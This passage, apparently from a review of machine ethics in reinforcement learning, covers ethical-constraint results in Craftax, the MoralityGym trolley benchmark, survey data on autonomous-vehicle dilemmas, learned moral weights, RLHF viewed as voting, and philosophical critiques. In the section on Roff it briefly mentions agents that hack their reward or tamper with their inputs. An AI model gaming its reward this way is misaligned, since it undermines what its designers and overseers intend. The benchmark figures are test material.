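The larger gap, with the weighted sum, partly reflects a laxer trade-off rather than a worse method. Singh and colleagues consider the comparison generous to the weighted sum because that agent has a slightly higher return. But along this curve a higher return goes with more killing, and the weighted-sum agent killed far more creatures overall. A stricter weighted-sum agent, with a return of 32.9, averaged only 1.18 killings in its worst tenth of episodes. The ESR agent still did better, with fewer killings in its worst episodes and about 1.3 more points.

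The ESR agent can see its running totals, which it needs to track how much of its budget is left, and this extra information might have explained the result. To check, the researchers gave the totals to weighted-sum agents as well. One of these, with a return of 32.5, averaged 1.12 in its worst tenth, close to the ordinary weighted-sum agent with a return of 32.9. The extra information alone did not reproduce the ESR agent's combination of return and restraint, so the training objective seems to be responsible.

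Larger budgets brought no benefit. With budgets of one, two and four killings, the average return was 34.2, 34.0 and 33.2, while the figure for the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10. Most of what the agent gains from killing comes from the first creature. A designer who wants no killing at all may not need ESR. An agent with a plain penalty of 10 and no early ending killed something in only about 1% of episodes and earned 31.8 points, compared with 30.9 for the strictest ESR agent, which almost never killed.

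### How far the Craftax result goes

The difference looks much bigger under Sustainability. At a return of about 34.5, the ESR agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes and the Lagrangian agent averaged 3.73. The ESR agent had a budget of one violation and exceeded it in 10% of episodes, while the Lagrangian agent had more than one violation in 55%.

These figures are hard to interpret. If a tenth of all episodes had at least two violations, the worst tenth should average at least 2, not 1.14. The ESR figures can both be right only if they average training runs with very different results, and Singh and colleagues report that one Sustainability run collapsed. They also regard this as the weaker test, because an extra unit of wood was worth only about 1.1 points and the penalty for taking it was 1, so the agent had little reason to use its budget.

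The Proportional Force rule was almost no test of ethical behaviour, because even without ethical training the agent made a forbidden attack only about 14 times in a million steps. The rule also measures proportionality poorly, since an agent that shoots back at a distant archer violates it.

This dilemma did expose a danger in learning an ethical score from examples. In one variant, the researchers trained a neural network on pairs of episodes that they had labelled using their own rule. Under Proportional Force, no episode in the collection had more than one violation, so the network had no examples of worse behaviour to learn from. At a game return of 40, it scored an episode with three violations higher (−21.9) than one with a single violation (−26.2). Agents trained on this score lost about 1.5 points and were no safer.

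All the results come from one game, with only three training runs per setting. The method is only approximate when the agent discounts future rewards. Singh and colleagues estimate that the approximation shifted returns by up to 3 or 4 points, as much as the ESR agent gave up to stay within a budget of one killing. The finding that a weighted sum can hide bad episodes follows from the mathematics, so it does not depend on these details. How much this matters in other environments is unknown.

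### Trolley problems with a ranking of norms

*MoralityGym* contains 98 problems set on small grids with trolleys, tracks and levers. The agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal square and loses 100 if it is harmed. Depending on the problem, it can pull levers, push bystanders or do both on the way, and what happens to the bystanders does not affect its task reward. The problems also vary in the number of humans, animals and robots at risk, and in whether the agent can sacrifice itself.

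A separate program scores the agent's morality. The user supplies a "morality chain", which is a list of norms in lexicographic order. Each norm requires or prohibits something, and a policy receives a score between 0 and 1 for how well it complies. The overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and the weight of each higher norm is

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / 0.01

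With two norms, the weights are therefore 200 and 1, and with three they are 20,200, 200 and 1. The weights differ this much so that an improvement of one percentage point on a higher norm counts for more than perfect compliance with all the norms below it.

In one scenario, a trolley is about to kill five people. The agent can divert it towards three others or push one bystander into its path. Suppose that the chain has two norms, one against harming someone by pushing them and one against harm in general, with harm measured as the number of deaths divided by five. By the formula, the scores are:

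| | Deaths | Pushing ranked as worse | Total harm ranked as worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Pushing is almost the worst possible behaviour under one chain and the best available under the other. The middle column also shows a weakness of steep weights. Switching saves two more lives than doing nothing but raises the score by only 0.002, so a researcher who looked only at overall scores would hardly notice whether the agent had saved them.

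The benchmark's experiments use four chains. "Utility" ranks harm to humans above harm to animals, and harm to animals above harm to robots. "Dual-process" ranks a ban on personally harming humans above reducing the number of humans harmed, then repeats the pattern for animals and robots. It is named after a psychological theory that people have both a fast, emotional aversion to harming someone directly and a slower ability to weigh outcomes. The other two chains add a norm against harm to the agent itself.

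### How the agents scored

The developers tested five agents, training most of them for a million steps. One acted at random. Another used a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and learned only from the task reward. A third used the same algorithm but lost 50 points for each unit of moral cost. The remaining two used methods from research on safe reinforcement learning, a Lagrangian version of PPO and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), both of which try to keep the moral cost under a limit. Some of the average scores were:

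| Scenario | Chain | Random | Task reward only | Lagrangian | CPO | Moral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic switch | Utility | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Seven-way switch problem | Utility | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |
| Push or switch | Utility | 0.249 | 0.163 | 0.037 | 0.873 | 0.946 |
| Push or switch | Dual-process | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 |
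| Push, switch or self-sacrifice | Dual-process with agent harm | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

The agent with the moral penalty scored highest in all 14 combinations of scenario and chain. Its reward is just a weighted sum of a task term and an ethics term, the method whose theoretical limits are best known. The result fits the proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that a large enough ethical weight is sufficient, since the moral cost here already includes the ranking of norms.

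The random agent outscored the agent trained only on the task in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the Lagrangian agent in 13. An agent that has learned to walk straight to its goal leaves the lever alone, whereas a random one sometimes pulls it by accident. The random agent even beat CPO in two scenarios with self-sacrifice, but a high score can mean that the agent did very little. It scored 0.955 in one of these scenarios, probably because the top norm in the chain forbids pushing humans, and an agent moving at random is rarely in the right place to push someone at the right moment.

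The scores for single norms are more informative. The agent trained only on the task was good at keeping itself safe, which its reward encouraged, but bad at protecting humans. CPO and the agent with the moral penalty were good at protecting humans but scored poorly on avoiding harm to themselves. In the dual-process problems, the agent with the moral penalty never harmed a human by pushing, and CPO scored almost perfectly on minimising the number of humans harmed.

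*MoralityGym* measures harm differently from the Craftax study. It averages each norm's score over the test episodes (100 by default), and its moral cost counts a broken prohibition only once per episode. An agent that pushes somebody to their death in 1% of episodes would score 0.99 on average on the norm against pushing, and there is a 37% chance that it would push nobody in 100 test episodes.

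### Whose right answer?

LaCroix and Luccioni argued in 2025 that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark needs correct answers, and they think researchers who take those answers from moral dilemmas misunderstand what dilemmas are for. Philosophers use the trolley problem to bring out disagreements between theories, so anyone who marks one choice as correct has already assumed a theory that the dilemma was meant to examine. They add that using such tests means assuming there are objective moral facts, which philosophers dispute. They recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because researchers then have to state which values they mean and whose values those are.

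The objection is strong against a benchmark with a single answer key, but weaker against *MoralityGym*, where the user chooses the chain and the score measures how closely an agent follows it. This is close to what LaCroix and Luccioni recommend. The Craftax rules are also explicit, and their makers describe the moral parameters as hand-chosen. But both benchmarks call an agent that complies "ethical", so a reader who sees only the score could think it measures more than compliance. Knoks and Slavkovik turn to philosophy for criteria for when an agent's behaviour counts as moral, a question that has to be answered before anything is measured.

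### Does counting violations test utilitarianism?

Singh and colleagues count harms per episode because later good conduct cannot compensate for them. They contrast this with a limit on electricity use, where a day of low use offsets a day of high use.

A utilitarian can agree that a dead creature is never compensated and still reject the conclusion. Utilitarians judge by the total, so a benefit in one episode can outweigh a harm in another, even if somebody else receives it. A utilitarian who counts each killing as equally bad should use the average, on which the four training methods tied. That utilitarian would even slightly prefer the Lagrangian agent in the table, which earned the same return as the ESR agent but killed about 49 creatures per 100 episodes instead of 56. With only three training runs each, that difference may be chance, but it shows that the two measures can rank the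 same agents in opposite orders.

The argument about compensation does not clearly support a budget per episode either. If no victim's death can be compensated for, two creatures killed in separate episodes are wronged as much as two killed in the same one. Yet the ESR agent loses only about 1 for each killing when they happen in separate episodes, and almost a whole episode's return when they happen in the same one. The result also depends on how the designer divides the game into episodes. If episodes ended twice as often, the same budget would permit twice as many killings. Only a budget of zero avoids this, and a deontologist who forbids killing would presumably want that.

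A utilitarian has a reason to look at single episodes when harms get worse as they accumulate. For example, a forest may recover if the agent takes 9 units of wood but die if it takes 30. The designer should then convert the damage in each episode into lost welfare before averaging, as ESR does. How steeply the harm must rise before ESR does better depends on the agents being compared. In the No Killing results, two killings in one episode would have to be about ten times as bad as one before the ESR agent did less harm than the Lagrangian agent.

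The bigger obstacle is that counting violations doesn't measure welfare. The Craftax detector counts a dead cow and a dead snail equally, and counts an extra log whether or not any creature needed the tree. It gives no credit for helping others, so an agent that stood still until it starved would have a perfect ethical record. Its game return would be low, but that return measures achievements and the agent's own health, not the welfare of others.

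*MoralityGym* comes closer, because its Utility chain counts how many are harmed and gives credit for choosing the smaller number. But the chain puts humans strictly first. Sparing one human out of five adds 0.2 × 20,200 = 4,040 to the weighted total, while sparing every animal in the scenario adds 200. *MoralityGym* justifies this order partly with evidence that people judge harm to humans to be more serious, and partly by claiming that human welfare is more complex. A classic utilitarian would accept that a human may have more to lose, but would still compare the amounts of harm, so enough animals in enough pain would outweigh one minor human injury. The chain also counts harm to robots, which makes sense to a utilitarian only if robots have welfare.

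To test for utilitarianism, a benchmark needs tasks in which breaking a familiar rule produces more welfare than following it, and it must record gains as well as losses. The trolley problems with a push option meet the first condition, but the three Craftax rules do not, because only the agent gains from breaking them. An agent could pass all three Craftax tests by following a simple list of prohibitions. Similarly, the language model trained on summed payoffs looked utilitarian until it played a game in which cooperating lowered the total.

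## Evidence from people: surveys, judgments and learned weights

A weighted sum needs weights, and an agent that is uncertain between moral theories needs a credence in each one. In most work so far, designers chose these numbers themselves, but they could instead ask people or infer the numbers from what people do. Human data can also show how much people disagree.

Surveys have collected millions of real judgments about machines. Algorithms that learn moral weights are less well tested, because their developers have mostly run them on simulated people.

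### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked whether a self-driving car should kill its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. They ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 US residents, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. Participants gave most ratings on a scale up to 100.

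| Survey | Participants | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it saved one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Median likelihood of buying: 50 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a relative |
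| 4 | 267 | Out of 100 points, the self-sacrificing car received a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for other people and 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for a law requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint, even when it saved ten people |
| 6 | 393 | Median likelihood of buying: 59 without such regulation, 21 with it |

People approved of utilitarian cars and wanted others to have them, but were less keen to own one. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, like the Prisoner's Dilemma. A government could normally solve such a dilemma by making everyone cooperate, but Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law might put people off buying a safer kind of car, and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

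A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose human drivers would cause 10,000 deaths a year, and replacing them all with self-driving cars would cut this to 1,000. If we treat the ratings in the sixth survey as market shares, 59% of drivers switch without the law, and there are 4,100 + 590 = 4,690 deaths. With the law, only 21% switch. Even if their cars never killed anyone, the remaining human drivers would cause 7,900 deaths, so a utilitarian government would allow cars that are not utilitarian.

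A stated likelihood of buying is a poor forecast of sales, especially for a product that hardly anyone had used in 2015. Bonnefon and colleagues say the gap may not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also warns against drawing early conclusions from surveys like these, which may not reflect the real situation.

In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had participants drive a simulated car in virtual reality instead of asking for their opinions. Participants generally spared as many of the simulated people as possible. One condition required self-sacrifice. Sparing the greater number fits utilitarianism, but it also fits any theory in which numbers matter when the options are otherwise equal.

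### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked them which of two groups it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reported 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, respondents preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

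The strength of these preferences varied between countries, which formed three broad clusters. One, made up largely of East Asian and Islamic countries, had a weaker preference for sparing the young. Another, which included Latin America, more strongly preferred to spare women, the fit and people of high status. A designer who used the worldwide average as weights would therefore impose some regions' priorities on others.

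According to *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), some of these preferences directly contradicted the guidelines of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving. The commission rules out choosing between people by personal features such as age. Neither the popularity of a preference for the young nor the commission's authority shows which view is right.

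Despite its size, the sample does not represent the population of any country, because anyone who found the website could take part. Some respondents also left questions unanswered or took part more than once. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, which scored respondents by how often they followed the principles of several moral theories, used only those who had answered all 13 dilemmas and taken part once. This left 51,122 people out of 1.3 million, or about 4%. The study also ignored the characters' gender, fitness and social status because none of its theories distinguishes between people on those grounds, although many respondents did.

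The experiment's design also makes it hard to estimate weights. *ConjointNet* (2025) points out that the experiment did not use the fully randomised design required by conjoint analysis, a standard way to estimate how much each feature of an option matters to people. In each set of 13 dilemmas, 12 focused on a single feature, such as age or the number of people, and only one was fully random. Choices between a child and an old man can show which of them people would spare, but they provide little information about how many old men people would give up for the child, which is the rate of exchange a scalarisation function needs.

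### What changes the answers

Respondents to the Moral Machine had to choose which of two groups to save. When *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* added a "no preference" option, participants chose it in nearly one in five scenarios. The results were otherwise similar, and participants still preferred to save more lives and to save people who were obeying the law. Forcing a choice can therefore make indifference, or a refusal to judge, look like a preference.

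Answers also depend on whose point of view people take. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* describes seven studies designed to replicate the Moral Machine, with more than 12,000 decisions from the US and Denmark, and perspective was one of the factors tested. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* found that people who imagined themselves as a pedestrian were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined themselves as the passenger were the least willing. All groups became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose. Pedestrians and neutral observers agreed once five or more lives were at stake, but passengers still favoured themselves. A designer who wants the judgments of an impartial observer, as in Harsanyi's theorem, should therefore not ask people to imagine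 themselves in the car.

People's moral judgments also depend on who is driving. In *Humans, machines, and double standards*, participants rated actions that spared the most lives as more justified, for both human drivers and self-driving cars. But they always judged the same action more justified when a human driver took it than when a car did. An act utilitarian would need a reason for this difference, since the same people live and die in both cases.

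### Ethical Pac-Man

Researchers can survey people about their judgments directly, or use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from their behaviour. The second method could help when people find it hard to put their values into words or numbers.

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, trained an agent on the video game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each dot, 500 for winning and 200 for each ghost eaten while the ghosts are "scared", and loses 500 for being caught by a ghost. The researchers decided that eating ghosts was wrong. Instead of telling the agent this, they gave it 100 demonstrations by a player that avoided ghosts.

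The system has three parts:

- Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the demonstrations, and the agent learns a "constrained" policy that maximises it.
- Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a second policy that maximises the game score.
- An "orchestrator" picks one of the two policies at each step, according to how far away the nearest scared ghost is. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much it values the inferred reward relative to the score.

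The constrained policy scored 1,269 points on average and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The score-maximising policy averaged 1,676 points. The combined agent ate many ghosts when λ was at most 0.215 and almost none when λ was above 0.22. At moderate values of λ, it played for points while no ghost was scared and switched to the constrained policy as soon as one was. The main advantage of this design is that an observer can see which policy is in control at any moment.

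The demonstrations did not come from people. The researchers trained a program with an additional penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, then made it act at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. This makes the experiment a useful check on the method, because the true rewards are known:

| | Dot | Win | Ghost eaten | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards, ordinary game | 10 | 500 | 200 | −500 |
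| Inferred from score-maximising play | 2.44 | 138.80 | 282.49 | −949.17 |
| True rewards, ghost-avoiding player | 10 | 500 | −800 | −500 |
| Inferred from ghost-avoiding play | 2.84 | 55.07 | −970.59 | −234.34 |

The scale of each row is arbitrary, so only the ratios matter. In the ordinary game, a win is worth two and a half times as much as a ghost, but under the inferred rewards it is worth only about half as much as a ghost. Noothigattu and colleagues note that the inferred rewards still lead to almost the same best play. For the ghost-avoiding player, eating a ghost is 1.6 times as bad as being caught, but the inferred ratio is about 4.1. Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so a designer who inferred moral weights this way could reproduce people's behaviour and still be badly wrong about how much they cared about each outcome.

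Knoks and Slavkovik object that the system has no separate moral reward. The inferred function mixes the penalty for eating ghosts with rewards for eating dots and winning, so it measures neither morality nor success in the game. They conclude that there is no principled basis for calling any of the agent's behaviour moral.

The objection reflects a general problem with demonstrations. The way a person drives to work shows both concern for pedestrians and a wish to arrive on time, and an algorithm has to separate the two. In Pac-Man, the designers could try to subtract the known game rewards from the inferred ones, but the errors in the table suggest that the remainder would be unreliable. The objection shows that the designers had no independent standard for saying that the agent behaved well, not that it behaved badly.

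### MORAL: demonstrations first, then questions

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) infers a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations, then learns how to weight these functions from a person's comparisons of pairs of outcomes.

The questions rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Peschl and colleagues use to turn rewards into probable answers. If r(A) is the total reward of a run A, the chance that a person prefers A to another run B is

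P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

When the rewards are equal, the chance that a person chooses A is 50%. The chance rises to about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to about 95% if it is higher by 3. The model therefore assumes that people answer more consistently when the difference in reward is larger.

In MORAL, r is a weighted sum of the experts' reward functions, and the agent starts with every set of weights equally probable. It then repeats a cycle:

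1. It trains for a while on the average of the weights it considers possible.
2. It picks two of its own recent runs whose comparison would rule out the most weights, whichever way the answer went.
3. It asks which run is better, and makes the weights that predicted the answer more probable.

The simplest test was a burning room with six people to rescue. The agent had a built-in reward for using a fire extinguisher, and learned the value of rescue from 50 demonstrations. A simulated judge always preferred the run that saved more people, and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with a standard method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone:

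| | MORAL | Single learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| People saved, out of 6 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Time spent extinguishing the fire | 40.1 | 12.3 |
| Questions asked | 25 | 1,000 |

MORAL needed far fewer questions, but it started with the demonstrations and the built-in reward, which the other method lacked. Its clearer benefit is that it did not neglect the fire while learning to save people. The judge's rule was a lexicographic order, and a weighted sum approximated it adequately here, as we would expect from the proofs about ethical weights.

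In a larger test, two experts gave conflicting demonstrations. One helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided stepping on vases. Peschl and colleagues then simulated a malicious judge who always preferred the run with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases during training, because both experts' rewards discouraged breaking them and the weights could not be negative. This protects the agent from a bad judge only if the experts are right. The same constraint would prevent a well-meaning judge from removing a prejudice that every expert shared.

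Careless answers were a bigger problem. When the simulated judge answered 10% of 50 questions at random, the agent's behaviour departed much further from the intended priorities, and real people are unlikely to be more consistent than the simulated judge was.

### The value systems of agents and societies

MORAL learns a reward for each expert. Methods in two papers from 2026 learn a reward for each named value, such as safety or comfort, and then learn the weights that different people put on those values. This separates disagreement about what a value means from disagreement about how much it matters.

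*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a two-stage method for learning value systems. First, people compare runs by a single value, rating how much more one run promotes it than the other, and a neural network learns a reward for that value from their answers. Inverse reinforcement learning is then used to infer the weights a particular person gives to each value from how that person behaves.

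People give much more information when they report how much better one run is than another than when they say only which is better. The paper proves that if they report this difference exactly, and the comparisons link all the runs, the learned rewards differ from the true ones only by the same constant for every run. If the reward is a weighted sum of p known features, p + 1 well-chosen runs are enough to recover it.

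An example about choosing a route shows why scale is important. A driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability:

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although the city route is better on efficiency, the value that matters more to them. If the designer had measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would be −1.0 for the city and −0.6 for the motorway. With the same weights, the totals would be −4.6 and −4.8, and the driver would take the city route. So "efficiency matters twice as much" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units.

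The test environments were a simulated fire in a high-rise building and a road network based on part of Shanghai, with 714 road segments. Simulated agents supplied the choices in both.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to many people at once. Its algorithm learns one shared meaning for each value, sorts people into groups with similar priorities, and trains a policy for each group. People keep comparing runs from the current policies, so that the learned rewards stay accurate for the behaviour they encourage.

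They tested it in a firefighting simulation with two values and in a version of the car environment from the proofs about ranked values. They held back half of each agent's comparisons to check the result, and averaged over ten runs:

| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| Different sets of weights among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups the algorithm found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
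| Comparisons predicted correctly | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Same, for an earlier method | 92.2% | 89.0% |

A few groups captured most of the disagreement, which is encouraging for designers who cannot build a separate system for every user. The algorithm was less successful at learning what comfort meant, and predicted only about 75% of comparisons correctly. Fewer than half of the policies for the firefighting groups were exactly on the true Pareto front, though most were close to it.

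Both papers assume that people nearly agree on what each value means. This may hold in medicine, where professionals share definitions, but the paper on agents points out that "fairness" can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal workload to another. The algorithm could wrongly treat such a disagreement as a difference in weights.

Both also describe their approach as a form of utilitarianism, because it treats a person's values as different sources of good that can be added. But the sum covers only one person's values, not the welfare of different people. The method for societies gives each group its own policy without deciding between them. A city with one fire brigade would therefore still need someone to combine the groups' priorities.

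### Human ratings as votes

Developers of language models usually face the same problem, because one model serves many users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model to fit one reward function to all the comparisons, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high reward. Knoks and Slavkovik report that Conitzer and colleagues, in a 2024 paper on social choice and AI alignment, see this method as increasingly the dominant way to make models behave well. Social choice is the theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision. It applies here because fitting a single reward function to people who disagree amounts to holding a vote.

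Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and would each gain 3 units of welfare from it, while 40% prefer answer B and would each gain 30. Neither group gains anything from the other answer. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the fitted reward for A is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The model therefore learns to give answer A, which produces an average welfare of 1.8, although B would produce 12. The fitted gap depends on how many people prefer A, so it would be the same if B's supporters each gained 3,000.

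Inconsistent raters can improve the result. If each person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards equal to their own gains, people with little at stake sometimes pick the answer they like less. If A's supporters gained only 1 unit each, they would choose A only 73% of the time. A would then win about 44% of all comparisons, and the model would correctly rank B higher. With a gain of 3 units each, they choose A 95% of the time, so A wins 57% of comparisons and the model still ranks A higher.

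The ratio between the best available average welfare and the average that a method achieves is called its distortion. In the example it is 12/1.8, or about 6.7. It is largest when most people barely prefer one answer and a few people have a great deal at stake. Suppose a share q of raters gain a tiny amount x from A, and the rest gain a large amount M from B. A's supporters choose it with a probability of about ½ + x/4, and B's supporters almost always choose B. A then wins more than half of all comparisons if

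q × x/4 > (1 − q) × ½

The average welfare from A is qx, so A can win when qx is only just above 2(1 − q). The average welfare from B is (1 − q)M, so the distortion can approach M/2, which is 15 when the largest gain is 30. If people answer with perfect consistency, the distortion has no limit.

With more than two answers, the result also depends on which ones the raters compare. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare only A and B, A gets the higher reward. If they compare all three pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. B then gets the higher reward, even though the raters' preferences are the same. The rewards here rank answers by Borda count, which has the weakness that the doomsday option showed in the trolley problems. A developer can change which answer wins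 by adding one that nobody ranks first.

Knoks and Slavkovik mention two further drawbacks of human feedback. Good behaviour learned this way may not carry over to new environments, and the only justification available for a model's decision is that it maximised the reward.

### Protecting the minority

One alternative is to apply maximin to groups of raters with similar preferences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues discuss an example, MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024. It finds these groups and then trains a single policy for everyone, meant to serve the worst-off group as well as possible.

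If the earlier example also included a compromise answer that gives everyone 2 units, maximin would choose it, because answers A and B each leave one group with nothing. Average welfare would be 2, slightly better than the 1.8 from A but far below the 12 from B. Maximin prevents a majority from ignoring a minority, but it does not aim for the highest total.

Maximin also depends on each group's zero point, as it did for Ann and Ben, and comparisons can't determine that zero point, however many are collected. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to all the majority's rewards would leave its predicted answers unchanged but make maximin choose B.

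Averaging the groups' rewards requires a common unit, though not a common zero. In this model, the unit depends on how consistently people answer. If two groups care equally about an issue but one answers hastily, the fitted rewards for the hasty group will be closer together, and its members will have less influence on the average.

### From preferences to welfare

Even a perfect record of people's preferences would not measure their welfare. A patient may prefer a reassuring answer to an accurate one and be worse off for it. Some utilitarians define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, but most of them count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed. Followers of Bentham would want to know how much pleasure or pain the answer caused, which a click on the preferred answer does not measure.

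In Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, the same participants approved of cars that sacrifice passengers but preferred to buy cars that do not. A designer who wants to maximise preference satisfaction must decide whether to count the moral opinion, the consumer choice or both. The moral opinion is already a judgment about how to weigh everyone's interests, so adding it to those interests would count some of them twice.

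Some researchers therefore treat public opinion as only one input. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgment in realistic traffic simulations, describes proposals for self-driving cars that combine ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgment. Experts can point out when a popular preference rests on a factual mistake or contradicts another preference the same people hold. But experts disagree about utilitarianism, so a designer who consults them still has to choose whose judgment to follow.

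## Philosophical analysis: what a reward function leaves out of a moral theory

Some objections apply whatever weights designers choose, even if better surveys could improve those weights. Nearly every agent described so far turns moral considerations into numbers and looks for the policy with the best score. Some critics think that this alone makes an agent utilitarian. Others think it leaves out parts of morality that no number can represent.

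### Is every reward maximiser a utilitarian?

In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Heather Roff argues that reinforcement learning builds hedonistic act utilitarianism into a system, whether or not its designers intend it. She bases this on several parallels:

- A utilitarian and a reinforcement learning agent both judge a present act by the value it will lead to.
- Both rely on a signal that is not itself moral. Utilitarians traditionally use pleasure and pain, and the agent uses reward.
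- Both aim for as much as possible, and both have to work with expected results.

Roff also thinks reinforcement learning and utilitarianism fail in the same ways. An agent that hacks its reward is only maximising, as its designers told it to. Bentham similarly held that the simple game of push-pin is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Other researchers have described agents that would tamper with their own inputs to receive more reward. Roff compares these agents to people who would enter Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which gives its users the best possible feelings in place of a real life.

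These parallels concern the form of a moral theory, but utilitarianism also specifies what to maximise, namely well-being. Suppose an agent's reward is −1 for each lie it tells and 0 otherwise. Its best policy is never to lie, however much good a lie would do, so the agent maximises reward without being a utilitarian.

Roff's examples of utilitarianism fit egoism better. She describes a utilitarian who picks the option that gives herself the most pleasure, and she illustrates act utilitarianism with someone who jumps a queue because their own time seems more valuable. A utilitarian would also count the delay to everyone behind them. If reward is like pleasure, an agent that maximises its own reward resembles an egoist. It resembles a utilitarian only if the designer makes the reward track everybody's welfare. The experience machine is likewise a better objection to egoism than to utilitarianism,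 since a utilitarian who plugged in would abandon everyone they could have helped.

Roff considers the suggestion that designers could use several objectives, but replies that they would have no principled way to choose between them, because rankings and weights are arbitrary. It is fair to ask for a justification, but people with several values face the same demand, and an agent with several objectives need not be a hedonist. Roff's own remedies include constraints, a "trump" value such as fairness that settles conflicts, and satiation, in which the agent registers that it has had enough reward. A designer can write versions of all three in the same mathematics, which undercuts the claim that the mathematics commits anyone to utilitarianism.

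### Restating moral theories as maximisation

Philosophers use "consequentialising" to mean restating a rival theory, such as a ban on lying, as a theory about producing the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of a believer who thinks that acts are right when they accord with God's will, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. The restated theory ranks outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above those in which the agent breaks one, and requires the highest-ranked outcome. An "outcome" here includes the act itself as well as its effects.

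Philosophers restate other moral theories in consequentialist form for different reasons. Some are drawn to the idea that people should bring about whatever they ought to prefer, but want to avoid utilitarianism's harsher conclusions. Others want to show that consequentialism and its rivals differ only in notation, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar restates his deontological theory so that he can use decision theory to apply it under uncertainty. Designers of reinforcement learning agents are in much the same position as Lazar, since they need a number to train on but need not believe that it explains why anything is right.

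The method has limits. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that a moral theory is equivalent to maximising a single good exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: the same options are right whoever is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any choice that includes x.

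Agent neutrality is the easiest of the three conditions for a designer to avoid, because each robot can be penalised for its own lies only. Brown does not count this as maximising a single good, because each robot has a different aim. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues instead that even an agent-neutral theory can include such constraints. The robots can be trained this way whichever view is right. The other two conditions are harder to avoid. When there are finitely many policies, at least one always has the highest score, so the scores can never make every option wrong. And if each policy's score does not depend on the alternatives, the agent automatically satisfies dominance.

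Absolute bans cause a further difficulty. According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, restating an absolute ban on lying means, roughly, that each agent assigns infinite disvalue to its own lies. But then a policy with a one in a million chance of a lie and a policy of lying all day both have an expected value of minus infinity, so the agent has no basis for preferring the first. A lexicographic order avoids this, because the agent can first minimise the expected number of lies and then consider everything else.

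A moral theory restated as a ranking of outcomes can give all the same verdicts and still lose the original theory's explanation of them. Early critics such as W. D. Ross objected that breaking a promise is bad because it is wrong, not the other way round. Christopher Howard discusses a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He argues that the restated theory forbids the killing because you ought to prefer an outcome in which your own hands are clean, when the real reason is the value of the person you would kill. Defenders answer that respect for the victim can itself explain why you ought to prefer that outcome. This seems a good reply when the theory is held by a person, but a reward of −100 for killing includes neither explanation.

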